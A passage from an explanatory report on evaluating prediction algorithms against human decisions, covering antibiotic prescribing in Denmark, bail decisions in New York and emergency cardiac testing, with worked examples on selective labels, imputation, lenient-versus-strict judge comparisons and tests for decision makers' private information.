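The difference in the second row is weak evidence about who was better at predicting which drugs would work. The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, with a confidence interval from −2 to 10.3 percentage points. The algorithm and the prescribers differed in the type of drug they chose. About 90 percent of the algorithm's effective choices were in the Access category, compared with 15 percent of the prescribers'. A doctor who knew exactly which drugs would work, but gave no weight to the Access category, could do just as badly as the prescribers on the second row's measure.

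The Boston doctors had little reason to aim for Access drugs. The United Nations set its target of 70 percent of antibiotic use coming from these drugs in 2024, years after the doctors wrote these prescriptions. The doctors may also have had a goal that the simulation does not score. Nearly half of the patients had no recorded diagnosis of a urinary infection, and doctors who are unsure where an infection is have good reason to choose a drug that works against many kinds of bacteria. When Howard and colleagues repeated the comparison on 112 patients with a recorded urinary infection and known allergy history, the main results held. This makes uncertainty about the diagnosis a weaker explanation, although the recorded diagnosis may reflect what doctors learned after prescribing.

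The algorithm chose an effective drug about as often as the doctors did and chose drugs from the preferred category much more often, so it comes close to doing better on the scored outcomes whatever weight each is given. This is fairly good evidence that doctors could have used narrower drugs more often without leaving more infections treated with an ineffective drug, but much weaker evidence that they were making mistakes by their own standards. To test for such mistakes, analysts could estimate the weights behind the Boston doctors' choices and run the algorithm with those. If it still did better, the improvement would come from its predictions rather than from a change of goals.

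The weights also depend on which clinicians take part. General practitioners and infection specialists preferred oral drugs, while intensive care doctors preferred intravenous ones. Gentamicin replaced nitrofurantoin as the drug with the highest median value when the weights came from intensive care doctors or surgeons. Only five of the 49 participants were general practitioners, although most antibiotic prescribing happens in primary care. An evaluator who wanted weights for the Danish clinics would need many more general practitioners.

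A ranking of drugs could not supply β, because the exercise assumed that the doctor had already decided to treat. It would be more direct to ask doctors how likely an infection has to be before they prescribe without waiting for the laboratory. Their answer is β, provided it matches what they would do with a real patient.

### Goals that the score leaves out

All these methods can fail if the payoff omits something that decision makers care about. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. A tool may seem to outperform people because they accepted worse results on the measured outcome to do better on an unmeasured one. Ludwig and Mullainathan warned in 2021 that checking an algorithm against several goals was not yet standard practice in criminal justice.

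Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of a missed court date, but they may also have worried about violence. Suppose they knowingly jailed some dangerous people who were likely to appear in court, and released some harmless people who weren't. An algorithm that ranked defendants by the risk of a missed court date would reduce missed dates but increase violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this problem by measuring several outcomes in each simulation, releasing the same share of defendants as the judges had. The table shows how far each outcome fell compared with the judges' decisions.

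| Model trained to predict | Missed court dates | Any new arrest | Arrest for violent crime | Arrest for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | 24.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Any new arrest | 15.0% | 17.7% | 30.9% | 40.9% |
| Murder, rape or robbery | 3.4% | 8.4% | 42.8% | 57.3% |

Every outcome improved under every model, so a concern about violence does not explain away the gains. The outcomes improve together because the risks overlap. Among the 1 percent of released defendants with the highest predicted risk of missing court, 4.8 percent were arrested for murder, rape or robbery, compared with 1.9 percent of all released defendants. The choice of model still depends on values, because the one that best prevents serious violence does little to reduce missed court dates. The gains also rely on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

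Judges might also have accepted more missed court dates to avoid jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants. The algorithm did not use race, but other information in the records could act as a proxy for it. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9 percent of the people in jail under the judges and 90.1 percent under the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues then ranked defendants by risk within each racial group and stopped detaining Black or Hispanic defendants once the number detained from that group matched the judges' number. Missed court dates fell by 24.6 percent, almost the same as without the limit. When the researchers required equal release rates for all groups, the Black and Hispanic share of the jail population fell to 82 percent, and missed court dates still fell by 23.0 percent.

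These results are strong evidence that the gains did not depend on jailing more people from minority groups. But the adjusted rules avoid this by using different risk cut-offs for different races, so two defendants with the same predicted risk could receive different decisions because of their race. Many people would consider that unfair, and a court might not allow it. The check measures racial equity in the make-up of the jail population, but not in the treatment of individuals.

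Some goals do not appear in the data. A judge may hesitate to jail someone who would lose a job or leave children without a carer, but the New York records do not include employment or family circumstances. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in a 1981 Philadelphia experiment, in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions. The judges who received the guidelines made decisions closer to the recommendations, though they should have ignored them if they were already making the best decisions by their own wider standards. This suggests that they learned something useful from the predictions, but judges may also follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame. The experiment cannot show that using the New York algorithm would have served goals that nobody recorded.

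Even a measured outcome can hide differences that matter. Jailing the same number of people can do more harm if the new detainees have more to lose than the people they replace. In Denmark, Ribers and Ullrich found that the delegation rule kept the total number of treated infections unchanged but led to treatment for more infected women, fewer infected men and fewer infected immigrants. The payoff counts every infection equally, so these shifts do not affect the score. Ribers and Ullrich then divided patients in turn by age, sex, income and immigration status, and chose a separate cut-off for each group to keep its number of treated infections constant. Prescribing still fell by 6.1 to 8.1 percent, so protecting these groups made the reduction at most about two percentage points smaller. Such a check protects only the groups that analysts think to examine, and it does not help a patient whose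 treatment the rule delays, even if someone else in the group is treated sooner.

### Whose weights should count

A doctor sees the patient who will suffer if treatment comes late, but not the people who may later catch a resistant infection. Because much of the harm from a prescription falls on those people, there is a good case for using society's weight to decide whether a policy is worth adopting. The doctor's weight still matters for predicting how doctors will respond to the policy. In the Danish simulations, a rule that replaced doctors' decisions left a sizeable share of clinics worse off by their own estimated weights, and doctors at those clinics would have reason to resist it. Analysts should therefore score a policy with both weights.

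Before overruling doctors, a ministry should find out why their weights differ from its own. Ribers and Ullrich note that this weight, β, combines how much harm a doctor believes resistance causes with how much the doctor cares about that harm. Doctors who underestimate the harm may change their minds when they see better evidence. Others may accept the ministry's estimate and still put their own patient first, and more data will not settle that disagreement.

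The law sometimes specifies part of the scoring. New York's specified which outcome judges should consider, but not how many people they should jail to prevent one missed court date. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the risk thresholds in American criminal justice tools sometimes come from developers, sometimes from government agencies and sometimes from both. Knowing how a model works gives developers no special authority to decide how much a defendant's freedom is worth. A public body that answers for the consequences is better placed to decide that, and it should do so before seeing the simulated results, so that people who favour a policy can't choose the weight that makes it win. With the 100 invented patients, a weight of 0.3 would favour treating the whole middle group, while 0.5 would favour treating none of it.

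## Estimating outcomes that past decisions hid

To score a policy, analysts need to know the outcome of every case that the policy would decide differently. The Danish study has these outcomes for every patient. The New York bail records have them only for released defendants, because someone in jail cannot miss a court date. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for cases decided one way. In machine learning, a label is a recorded outcome.

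The gap matters because judges try to jail the people who seem most likely to abscond, sometimes for reasons that the records leave out. The released defendants are therefore not the fair sample of all defendants that random jailing would leave. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says the core problem for evaluators is that their data come from the system of decisions they hope to improve. Even the New York model's AUC measures only how well the model ranks the defendants whom judges released.

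### Only half of a swap is visible

Imagine 1,000 defendants. Judges release 700 of them, of whom 105 miss court, and jail the other 300. A proposed rule also releases 700 people, but it swaps 100 of them. It jails 100 of the released defendants, who missed court at a rate of 40 percent, and releases 100 of the jailed defendants in their place. Let q be the share of these newly released people who would miss court. The number of missed court dates becomes:

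105 − 40 + 100q = 65 + 100q

| Failure rate of the newly released, q | Missed court dates | Change from the judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 | −40 |
| 10% | 75 | −30 |
| 40% | 105 | 0 |
| 100% | 165 | +60 |

Analysts can count the 40 missed dates that the rule prevents from the records, but they can't use the records to find q, the share of newly released people who would miss their dates. Depending on q, the rule could be a great success or a serious mistake. The rule reduces missed dates if q is below 40 percent, so analysts don't need its exact value. They only need to judge whether it could be 40 percent or higher.

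Some policies can be evaluated without estimating hidden outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a system that warns judges when they are about to release someone with a high predicted risk. If the cut-off were about 40 percent and judges heeded every warning, the share of defendants in jail would rise by 2.9 percentage points and missed court dates would fall by 11.8 percent. This estimate requires no guesses about jailed defendants because the policy releases nobody new. Estimates for a policy that only released more people would depend entirely on such guesses.

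### Borrowing outcomes from similar cases

The simplest remedy is imputation, in which analysts assign each jailed defendant the failure rate of released defendants with similar records. If the released people who resemble the 100 newly released defendants missed court 10 percent of the time, analysts set q at 10 percent and conclude that the rule would prevent 30 missed court dates.

Imputation assumes that, among people with the same recorded data, those in jail are no riskier than those who went free. Statisticians call this assumption selection on observables, or say that the outcomes are missing at random given the data. It fails if judges have private information and use it well. Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of gang tattoos, which a judge can see but which aren't in the records. Suppose half of the 100 newly released people have such a tattoo and would miss court 60 percent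 of the time, and the other half would miss it 10 percent of the time. Then q is 35 percent, and the rule prevents only 5 missed dates, a sixth of what imputation would have estimated.

The assumption is easier to defend when the data include more of what the judge knew. For this reason, *Triage Score* (2026), which develops a risk assessment method for decisions that people make with an algorithm's help, adjusts for written text. But text cannot capture everything, and a defendant's manner in court may never be recorded.

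Imputation also requires that judges released some similar people. If every judge jails defendants with a certain kind of record, analysts have no similar people whose outcomes they can use, even if they can see everything the judges saw. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail even when no unrecorded factor influenced the decisions. It proposes using agreement among experts to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This can help when the experts are right, but if they all make the same mistake, the model would reproduce it.

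How to treat these cases is partly a legal question. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of handling Pennsylvania cases in which judges had denied bail, using three kinds of machine-learning model, and considers whether each way is legally legitimate. For example, a method that assumed all of these defendants would have failed on bail would count against them something they never had the chance to do.

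### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Decision makers often differ in how readily they act, so some of the outcomes that one judge's decisions hide are visible in another's cases. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method called contraction, which uses these differences to evaluate predictions when decision makers may know things that the data omit.

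Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 14 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 11 miss court. Analysts rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk and simulate jailing the riskiest 10. If 5 of those 10 missed court, then 9 of the remaining 80 did. The simulated policy releases as many people as the strict judge, but two fewer of them miss court. Every outcome in the calculation comes from a defendant who was actually released.

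Comparing the two judges also lets us estimate how some of the people the strict judge jailed would have behaved. The lenient judge released 10 more people and had 3 more missed dates. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge did, the additional 10 people have a failure rate of 30 percent. But we can't estimate from this comparison how the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed would have behaved. Contraction is therefore good for testing policies stricter than the most lenient decision maker, and it works best when that person is very lenient and has handled many cases.

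Both calculations assume that the judges received similar defendants. This is plausible under quasi-random assignment, where a rota or shift determines who hears each case. The assumption would fail if a court sent its most serious cases to its strictest judge. Contraction also assumes that the lenient judge was no better than the strict one at using private information. Otherwise the simulated policy benefits from the lenient judge's skill in choosing the first 10 people to jail, and analysts may wrongly credit that skill to the algorithm.

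Other administrative quirks can serve the same purpose. *Triage Score* lists, among other approaches, studies of tools whose recommendation changes at a fixed score, since people just above and just below the cut-off are much alike but may receive different decisions. It also lists studies of tools introduced in different places at different times. For courts that already use an algorithm, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops similar quasi-experimental methods to measure whether judges' overrides make decisions more accurate.

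### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues began with 1,460,462 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013. They removed those that never reached a release decision, for example because the police issued a ticket or the court disposed of the case at the first hearing. This left 758,027 defendants. They reserved 203,338 for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date. The judges received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the study compares the algorithm with people who already had some statistical help.

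In New York, the judge who hears a case depends largely on who is working in the courtroom that day. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and found no sign that lenient judges there saw different kinds of defendants from strict ones. When they divided the judges in each group into fifths by leniency, the most lenient fifth released 82.9 percent of defendants and the strictest released about 61 percent.

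If judges ranked defendants as the algorithm does, stricter judges would differ from lenient ones only by jailing a few more of the riskiest people. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all the additional people they jailed from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The rest came from throughout the range of predicted risk. The next table uses contraction to show the effect of these choices, starting from the most lenient fifth of judges. The study uses "crime" as shorthand for its main outcome, which in New York is a missed court date.

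| | Increase in share of defendants jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth: judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| Algorithm, preventing as many missed dates | 2.8 points | 9.9% |
| Average of the four stricter fifths: judges | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
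| Algorithm, preventing as many missed dates | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

On average, the stricter judges could have prevented the same number of missed dates with about half as much additional jailing.

The algorithm's apparent advantage might have come from the most lenient judges being better at spotting dangerous defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on people whom those judges had released, then using it to predict the behaviour of people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been better at spotting danger, the people they released would have been safer than their records suggested, and the model would have underestimated failures among the stricter judges' defendants. But its predictions were about right at every level of risk. If leniency reflected better private information, a judge's released defendants should also have behaved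 worse than predicted when that judge was releasing fewer people than usual. The researchers checked for this pattern and did not find it.

These checks make the comparison convincing, but it provides little information about the 17 percent of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, and it covers only policies that add people to jail. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm ranked everyone, Kleinberg and colleagues had to impute outcomes for the jailed defendants it would release. They used 40 percent of their working data to train the risk model, another 40 percent to impute the missing outcomes and the remaining 20 percent to measure results. Keeping the first two parts separate prevents the risk model from being judged against imputed outcomes that share its errors.

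In the simulation, the algorithm would reduce missed court dates by 24.7 percent, as mentioned earlier, if it jailed as many people as the judges did. It would jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people if the number of missed court dates stayed the same. The algorithm also did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, so a few poor decision makers do not explain the gain. In a second set of data, covering 151,461 people arrested for felonies in 40 large American counties, the corresponding reductions were 18.8 and 24.5 percent, but the outcome there included new arrests as well as missed court dates.

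#### How far imputation could mislead

Most of the New York gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose behavior is therefore on record. Likewise, in the invented example, replacing 100 released people who fail at 40 percent with people who fail at 15 percent, the average for released defendants, would prevent 25 missed dates. Choosing replacements who fail at 10 percent would prevent only 5 more. So a rule can do well without being very good at finding low-risk people in jail. It still does badly if jailed defendants are far riskier than they look, because releasing them cancels out the gain from jailing the high-risk ones.

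Kleinberg and colleagues examined this danger by combining imputation with what they knew about lenient judges. Suppose the most lenient judges would have released 80 of the 100 newly released defendants, all of whom have a predicted risk of 10 percent. Because the predictions were accurate for people whom those judges released, analysts can assume that 10 percent of the 80, or 8 people, would miss court. Even lenient judges would have jailed the other 20, perhaps for a good reason, so the test multiplies their predicted risk by a factor α (alpha), capped at 100 percent. If α is 3, then 6 of the 20 would miss court and q is 14 percent. In the most pessimistic version, all 20 would miss court, which makes q 28 percent and gives 93 missed dates in total, still fewer than the judges' 105. Even in that version, the rule would stop being an improvement only if the lenient judges would have jailed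 more than a third of the 100.

When Kleinberg and colleagues made the same pessimistic assumption about New York, 58.3 percent of the reduction in missed court dates remained, as did 44.2 percent of the reduction in jailing. That leaves a fall of about 14 percent in missed dates, or of roughly 18 percent in the number of people jailed. The true gains are probably larger, because lenient judges very likely jail some people who would have appeared in court. The test assumes that the lenient judges received cases similar to other judges' and that the predictions are accurate for everyone the lenient judges would have released. If both assumptions hold, the test is strong evidence that judges' private information cannot account for the whole gain.

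### Bounds when little is known

Analysts can also calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. In the example with 1,000 defendants, the number of missed court dates must be between 65 and 165. This range doesn't overstate what the data show, but here it includes both a large improvement and a disastrous increase, so it isn't enough to decide whether to adopt the rule.

Quasi-random assignment can narrow the range. Of the strict judge's 100 defendants, 11 missed court and 20 were jailed, so between 11 and 31 would have missed court if all had been released. The lenient judge's cases give a range of 14 to 24. Because the two groups of defendants are similar, the true rate for both should lie between 14 and 24 percent, apart from chance differences. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) derives bounds of this kind for people with the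 same recorded data, and shows that the highest lower bound comes from the most lenient decision maker. The range narrows as that decision maker's release rate rises, and it would shrink to a single value if anyone released everybody.

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between trusting imputation completely and assuming the worst. Analysts suppose that an unrecorded factor makes judges more likely to jail someone and that person more likely to abscond, then recalculate the policy's effect for different strengths of this factor. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) develops a Bayesian version and illustrates it with more than 150,000 bail decisions from a large city. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew the true answer and hid part of it, the method estimated policy effects accurately under a variety of conditions and did better than older,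 non-Bayesian methods. For a real court, someone still has to decide how strong the hidden factor could plausibly be. Comparing it with a recorded factor helps, for example by asking whether anything a judge sees in the courtroom could matter as much as a history of missed court dates.

#### What bounds can establish about a whole set of rules

Data can sometimes show that a rule is a poor choice even when its exact performance is unknown. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for two groups in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule using the same data improves fairness or either group's accuracy without worsening another of these three measures. For their most general result, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how close the groups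 are in the share of people who receive each decision.

The missing outcomes affect the rule and all its competitors at once, so analysts have to assume the same outcomes for both rules in a comparison, and repeat the comparison for every set of outcomes that the data allow. Liu, Molinari and Velez reduced this to a manageable optimization problem. Without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing, they can tell whether an existing yes-or-no rule could be on the frontier under at least one possible set. If it could not, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

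We can sometimes tell which of two decision rules is more accurate without knowing exactly how many errors either makes. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, judges released 90 of them, and 60 of those 90 missed court. Whatever the other 10 would have done if released, a rule that releases all 100 makes at least 60 wrong decisions, and a rule that jails all 100 makes at most 40, so the second rule is more accurate.

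This measure of accuracy gives a needless detention the same weight as a missed court date, which many people would dispute. For other ways of scoring errors, Liu, Molinari and Velez can locate the frontier precisely, but only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded data and that every kind of person had some chance of having their outcome recorded. Imputation relies on the same assumptions, which are weak when judges have private information. The result that doesn't require them is most useful to a regulator who needs to know whether a better rule exists, and less useful to a court that wants to know how many missed dates a new rule would prevent.

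### Looking for the truth in later events

The best remedy is to use an outcome that becomes known whatever the decision was, as with the Danish laboratory results. In other fields, the outcome may be only partly known. For example, a patient whose heart attack goes undiagnosed may become seriously ill or die after going home, and hospital records can show this even if the patient was never tested.

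Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used such events to study 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors decided whether to test patients for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. The definitive test is cardiac catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and injects dye so that any blockage shows on an X-ray. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder than usual. Catheterization costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause a stroke or kidney failure, but a patient with an untreated blockage may die.

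The researchers trained a model on two thirds of the data to predict test results from information available when doctors made the decision. They used the remaining third to find groups of patients for whom the doctors' decisions looked wrong, then looked at what happened to those patients. This approach uses the prediction only to decide where to look for mistakes, and relies on health outcomes for evidence.

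#### Tests with little benefit

For patients who had the test, the results are known. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a group as over-tested if it had fewer positive results than average and its share of positive results was below:

cost of a test / (benefit of treating a patient who tests positive − cost of treatment)

If a test costs 1 unit and treating a patient who tests positive brings a net benefit of 20 units, testing a group is worthwhile only if more than 5 percent of them test positive.

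By this reasoning, many of the hospital's tests achieved very little. Testing as a whole cost $89,714 for each year of life saved, which American health economists would usually consider acceptable. But 62 percent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, so an evaluation based only on the overall figure would have missed most of the waste.

#### Patients who went without a test

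Under-testing is harder to establish, because nobody knows what the missing tests would have found. Many patients with a high predicted risk went home untested, but their doctors might have had good reasons. The doctors could see how ill a patient looked and could read the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the main data did not include.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer had the tracings for some patients, so they could check how far imputation would have misled them. Adding the tracing lowered the predicted risk for 97.5 percent of these patients, including all the untested patients who had seemed to be at highest risk. The original model had overestimated the risk because it lacked reassuring information that doctors had seen. An analyst who relied on imputation would have blamed doctors for some correct decisions.

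The researchers therefore counted deaths and other major cardiac events in the 30 days after each visit. Untested patients with a high predicted risk had these events at rates well above the threshold at which clinical guidelines recommend testing, and a third of the events led to death. This is much better evidence than the prediction alone, because the rates would have been low if the doctors had private information that correctly identified safe patients. In many cases, it also seems unlikely that the doctors recognized the risk but judged the patient too frail for invasive treatment, since a large fraction of the patients did not even receive an ECG or other cheap, harmless tests that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble.

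Later events are an imperfect substitute for a test result, because some patients with a blockage have no serious event within a month and some events have other causes. A high event rate also doesn't prove that testing would have helped. To find out whether it would have, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used quasi-random variation in testing. When patients arrive determines which staff treat them, and staff on some shifts test more than staff on others. They compared patients who came at the same hour and on the same day of the week but met different staff, and found that the patients' recorded characteristics were largely similar.

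Patients who arrived during shifts with more testing did not have significantly better health on average. But among patients with a high predicted risk, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year (a 32 percent reduction). This design cannot fully rule out that staff who test more also provide better care in other ways. But generally better care should have helped other patients too, and the study found no significant benefit on average.

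The evidence that some patients needed a test and did not get one is therefore strong, but the number of such patients is very uncertain. Across a range of simulated policies, it was between 15.6 and 99.5 percent of the number of patients the hospital tested. The finding also matters for policies that don't use predictions. On shifts when doctors tested less, they did fewer unnecessary tests but also tested fewer of the patients who needed it. A hospital that paid doctors to test less would probably reduce waste but also cause additional deaths.

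#### Models that rank untested patients backwards

Selective labels can make a model's accuracy uncertain. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that such labels can also reverse the model's ranking of patients, so that the safest appear to be at greatest risk. They studied models that use ECGs to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. The syndrome includes some conditions that show clearly on an ECG and others that may leave it looking normal.

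An invented example shows how the reversal happens. Each row describes 1,000 patients.

| ECG | Patients with disease | Tested | Diseased among the tested | Diseased among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks normal | 20 | 30 | 15 (50%) | 5 of 970 (0.5%) |
| Looks suspicious | 200 | 500 | 150 (30%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

Doctors seldom test a patient whose ECG looks normal unless something else worries them, such as severe symptoms. The patients they test despite a normal ECG are therefore often ill, and a model trained only on tested patients learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk. That association is correct for tested patients, so the model has made no statistical error, but among patients who went home untested, a normal ECG means lower risk.

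Schubert and colleagues tested three ECG models in an American emergency department. They trained the models on patients who had undergone catheterization, to predict who would then need a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open) or bypass surgery. They then checked whether these models could predict major cardiac events among untested patients over the next 30 days. The data included 65,854 untested visits and only 2,437 with catheterization. For comparison, they trained other models on Chinese patients to recognize particular conditions and applied them to the American patients.

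| Model trained to predict | AUC for stent or surgery, catheterized patients | AUC for cardiac events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or surgery (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 |
| Heart attack from a sudden blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |

All three models in the first row looked useful in patients who were tested by catheterization but did worse than guessing in untested patients. The model for blocked arteries looked weaker in tested patients but did well in untested ones, probably because this kind of heart attack tends to leave signs on the ECG. Unstable angina often does not, and the model trained to detect it ranked untested patients almost in reverse order of risk. Among the tenth of untested patients it scored lowest, 34.3 percent had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7 percent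 of the tenth it scored highest. A hospital that chose the model that performed best in tested patients would have picked one of the three that failed in untested patients.

The two columns measure different outcomes, so some change in AUC is expected. That alone would not explain values far below 0.5. All three models in the first row also ranked untested patients backwards when the outcome was death within 30 days. Schubert and colleagues produced the same reversal in a simulation with known risks, but only when doctors tested selectively and many cases of disease were invisible to the model. When testing was as selective as the simulation allowed, the ranking reversed once invisible cases exceeded about 35 to 40 percent of all disease.

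Reweighting, a common correction for this bias, gives more influence to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In the simulation, weights based on each patient's true chance of being tested prevented the reversal, but weights based on the ECG alone did not. Calculating the true chance required information that doctors had and the model lacked, and a hospital will rarely have all of it. The hospital can instead train the model to predict conditions that the ECG can reveal, or add symptoms and blood results to the model's data. Either way, it should check the predictions against later events in untested patients.

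## Testing for mistakes and private information

A decision that goes against a model's prediction is not necessarily a mistake, even when analysts know every outcome. A doctor who prescribes at once to a patient with a predicted risk of 20 percent may have private information, such as a dipstick result, that puts the risk much higher, or may agree with the prediction but have a preference weight below 0.2. If neither explanation applies, the doctor has misjudged the risk, and a prediction could help.

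The same doubt applies to the most striking disagreements in the bail data. Kleinberg and colleagues found that New York judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants in the riskiest 1 percent. More than half of those released then missed court, so the judges had not picked out only safe defendants. But they may have known how high the risk was and accepted it.

### Comparing cases with the same predicted risk

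If doctors knew only what is in the records, the patients they treated would be infected about as often as untreated patients with the same predicted risk. Ribers and Ullrich sorted the treated and untreated patients separately by predicted risk and divided each list into groups of 100. At the same predicted risk, the treated patients were infected more often, and the gap was widest at intermediate risk. Danish doctors therefore have private information, and it helps most where the model's predictions are least informative.

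To find out where this information came from, Ribers and Ullrich calculated a score for each patient:

ι = |y − m| − |y − d|

Here m is the predicted risk, and y and d are the infection and the prescription, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. For an infected patient with a predicted risk of 0.4, the score is 0.6 if the doctor prescribed and −0.4 if the doctor waited. The average score was 0.12 overall, but it was positive at intermediate risk and negative at low and high risk. Doctors used a dipstick in 72 percent of consultations, most often at intermediate risk, and the average score was about a quarter higher when they did. They treated 65 percent of infected patients when they used a dipstick and 48 percent when they did not. For uninfected patients, however, the score was lower with a dipstick, probably because false positives led to unnecessary prescriptions. Doctors choose whom to test,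 so these differences may not be entirely due to the dipstick.

The score is also biased in doctors' favor, because it compares a probability with a yes-or-no decision. Suppose every patient has a 25 percent risk and a doctor with no private information never prescribes. The doctor's average error is 0.25 and the model's is 0.375, so the doctor scores 0.125. An average of 0.12 is therefore weak evidence of private information. The positive scores in the middle of the risk range are stronger evidence, because a doctor without private information would score zero on average at a risk of 50 percent.

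Comparing outcomes at equal predicted risk also has limits. If each group covers a wide range of risk, the treated patients in it may simply have had higher predicted risks than the untreated ones. Some of what looks like private information may be in the records, in a pattern the model failed to learn. The comparison also needs outcomes for the people given each decision, which the bail records do not have.

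#### What the extremes reveal

Among the 100 treated patients with the lowest predicted risk, 27 had an infection. Among the 100 untreated patients with the highest predicted risk, 81 did. Private information cannot explain both figures if all doctors judge risk correctly and have the same preference weight, β. Such doctors treat patients whose risk is above β and leave the rest untreated, so apart from chance, the infection rate should be above β in any group they treat and below β in any group they don't. The weight would therefore have to be both below about 0.27 and above about 0.81.

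Doctors do not all have the same weight, though. A doctor with a weight of 0.2 could have treated the low-risk patients, and one with a weight of 0.85 could have left the high-risk patients waiting, without either misjudging anyone's risk. The figures are good evidence that moving prescriptions from the low-risk patients to the high-risk patients would treat more infections, but they do not prove that any individual doctor made a mistake by his or her own standards.

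Doctors might also have had good reasons to wait even when an infection was very likely. They might have wanted to find out which antibiotic would work, but when high-risk patients had *E. coli*, the most common cause of these infections, resistance to most of the usual drugs was only one to five percentage points higher among those who waited than among those treated at once. Some patients might also not have needed an antibiotic. Of the 1,820 infected patients whom doctors did not treat at first but whom Ribers and Ullrich's delegation rule would have treated immediately, 71.8 percent received an antibiotic once the laboratory result arrived. About a quarter of such infections clear up without treatment, so the doctors seem to have thought most of the others needed it.

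### Adding the decision to the model

A related test is to train the model twice, once with the usual data and once with the doctor's decision added. If the decision improves predictions for new patients, it contains information that the model did not extract from the records. In the study by Ribers and Ullrich, adding the decision raised the AUC from 0.725 to 0.79.

Evaluators can also calculate the gain separately for each clinic. In an earlier version of the study, covering 194 clinics, Ribers and Ullrich found that the AUC rose at most of them, but by very different amounts. It tended to rise more at clinics that ordered more laboratory tests per patient and less at clinics with older doctors. Ribers and Ullrich warn against ranking doctors' skill by these gains, because a decision reflects a doctor's goals as well as knowledge.

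For example, the doctor could divide the 30 patients at 40 percent risk in the first section's table into 13 patients, of whom 10 were infected, and 17 patients, of whom 2 were. With a weight of 0.4, the doctor treats only the 13, and adding this decision to the model improves its predictions considerably. With a weight of 0.1, the same doctor treats all 30, because even the 17 have a risk of about 12 percent. The decision then doesn't help predict which of the 30 are infected, although the doctor knows just as much as before.

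A rise in AUC is therefore evidence that the doctor has private information, though the lack of a rise is not evidence that the doctor has none. A rise also doesn't show that the doctor's decisions are good, because a doctor could add useful information from the examination and still give far too little weight to the patient's medical history.

### Comparing judges with a model of their own decisions

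Private information can do harm if people misread it. To test for this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant, using the recorded characteristics of the case but no data on who missed court. Psychologists have used this method, called judgmental bootstrapping, since at least the early 1970s.

When a judge's decision differs from the one predicted by a model of judges' decisions, something outside the records must have influenced it, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's mood. If these influences help judges recognise risk, the judges should do better than the model. If they are mostly unrelated to risk, the model should do better because it averages them out.

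In a hypothetical set of 200 defendants, half have missed court before, and 40 of these would miss it again if released. Of the other half, 10 would miss court. A judge jails 70 people from the first group and 30 from the second, choosing within each group by how nervous they look, which is unrelated to risk. On average, 19 of the people released miss court. A model that predicts this judge's decisions gives everyone in the first group a 70 percent chance of jail and everyone in the second a 30 percent chance. If a court jailed the 100 defendants with the highest chances, it would jail the whole first group, and only 10 people would miss court. But if looking nervous had identified exactly who would miss court, everyone the judge released would have appeared, and using the model instead would have led to more missed court dates.

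For the actual test, Kleinberg and colleagues started with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, as in the earlier comparison of strict and lenient judges. They then simulated jailing more of them, beginning with those whom judges were most likely to jail. The table compares the result with the earlier figures for the second most lenient fifth of judges and for the model of defendants' risk.

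| | Additional jailing needed to cut missed court dates by 9.9% | Fall in missed court dates from jailing 6.6 points more |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model of judges' decisions | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
| Model of defendants' risk | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

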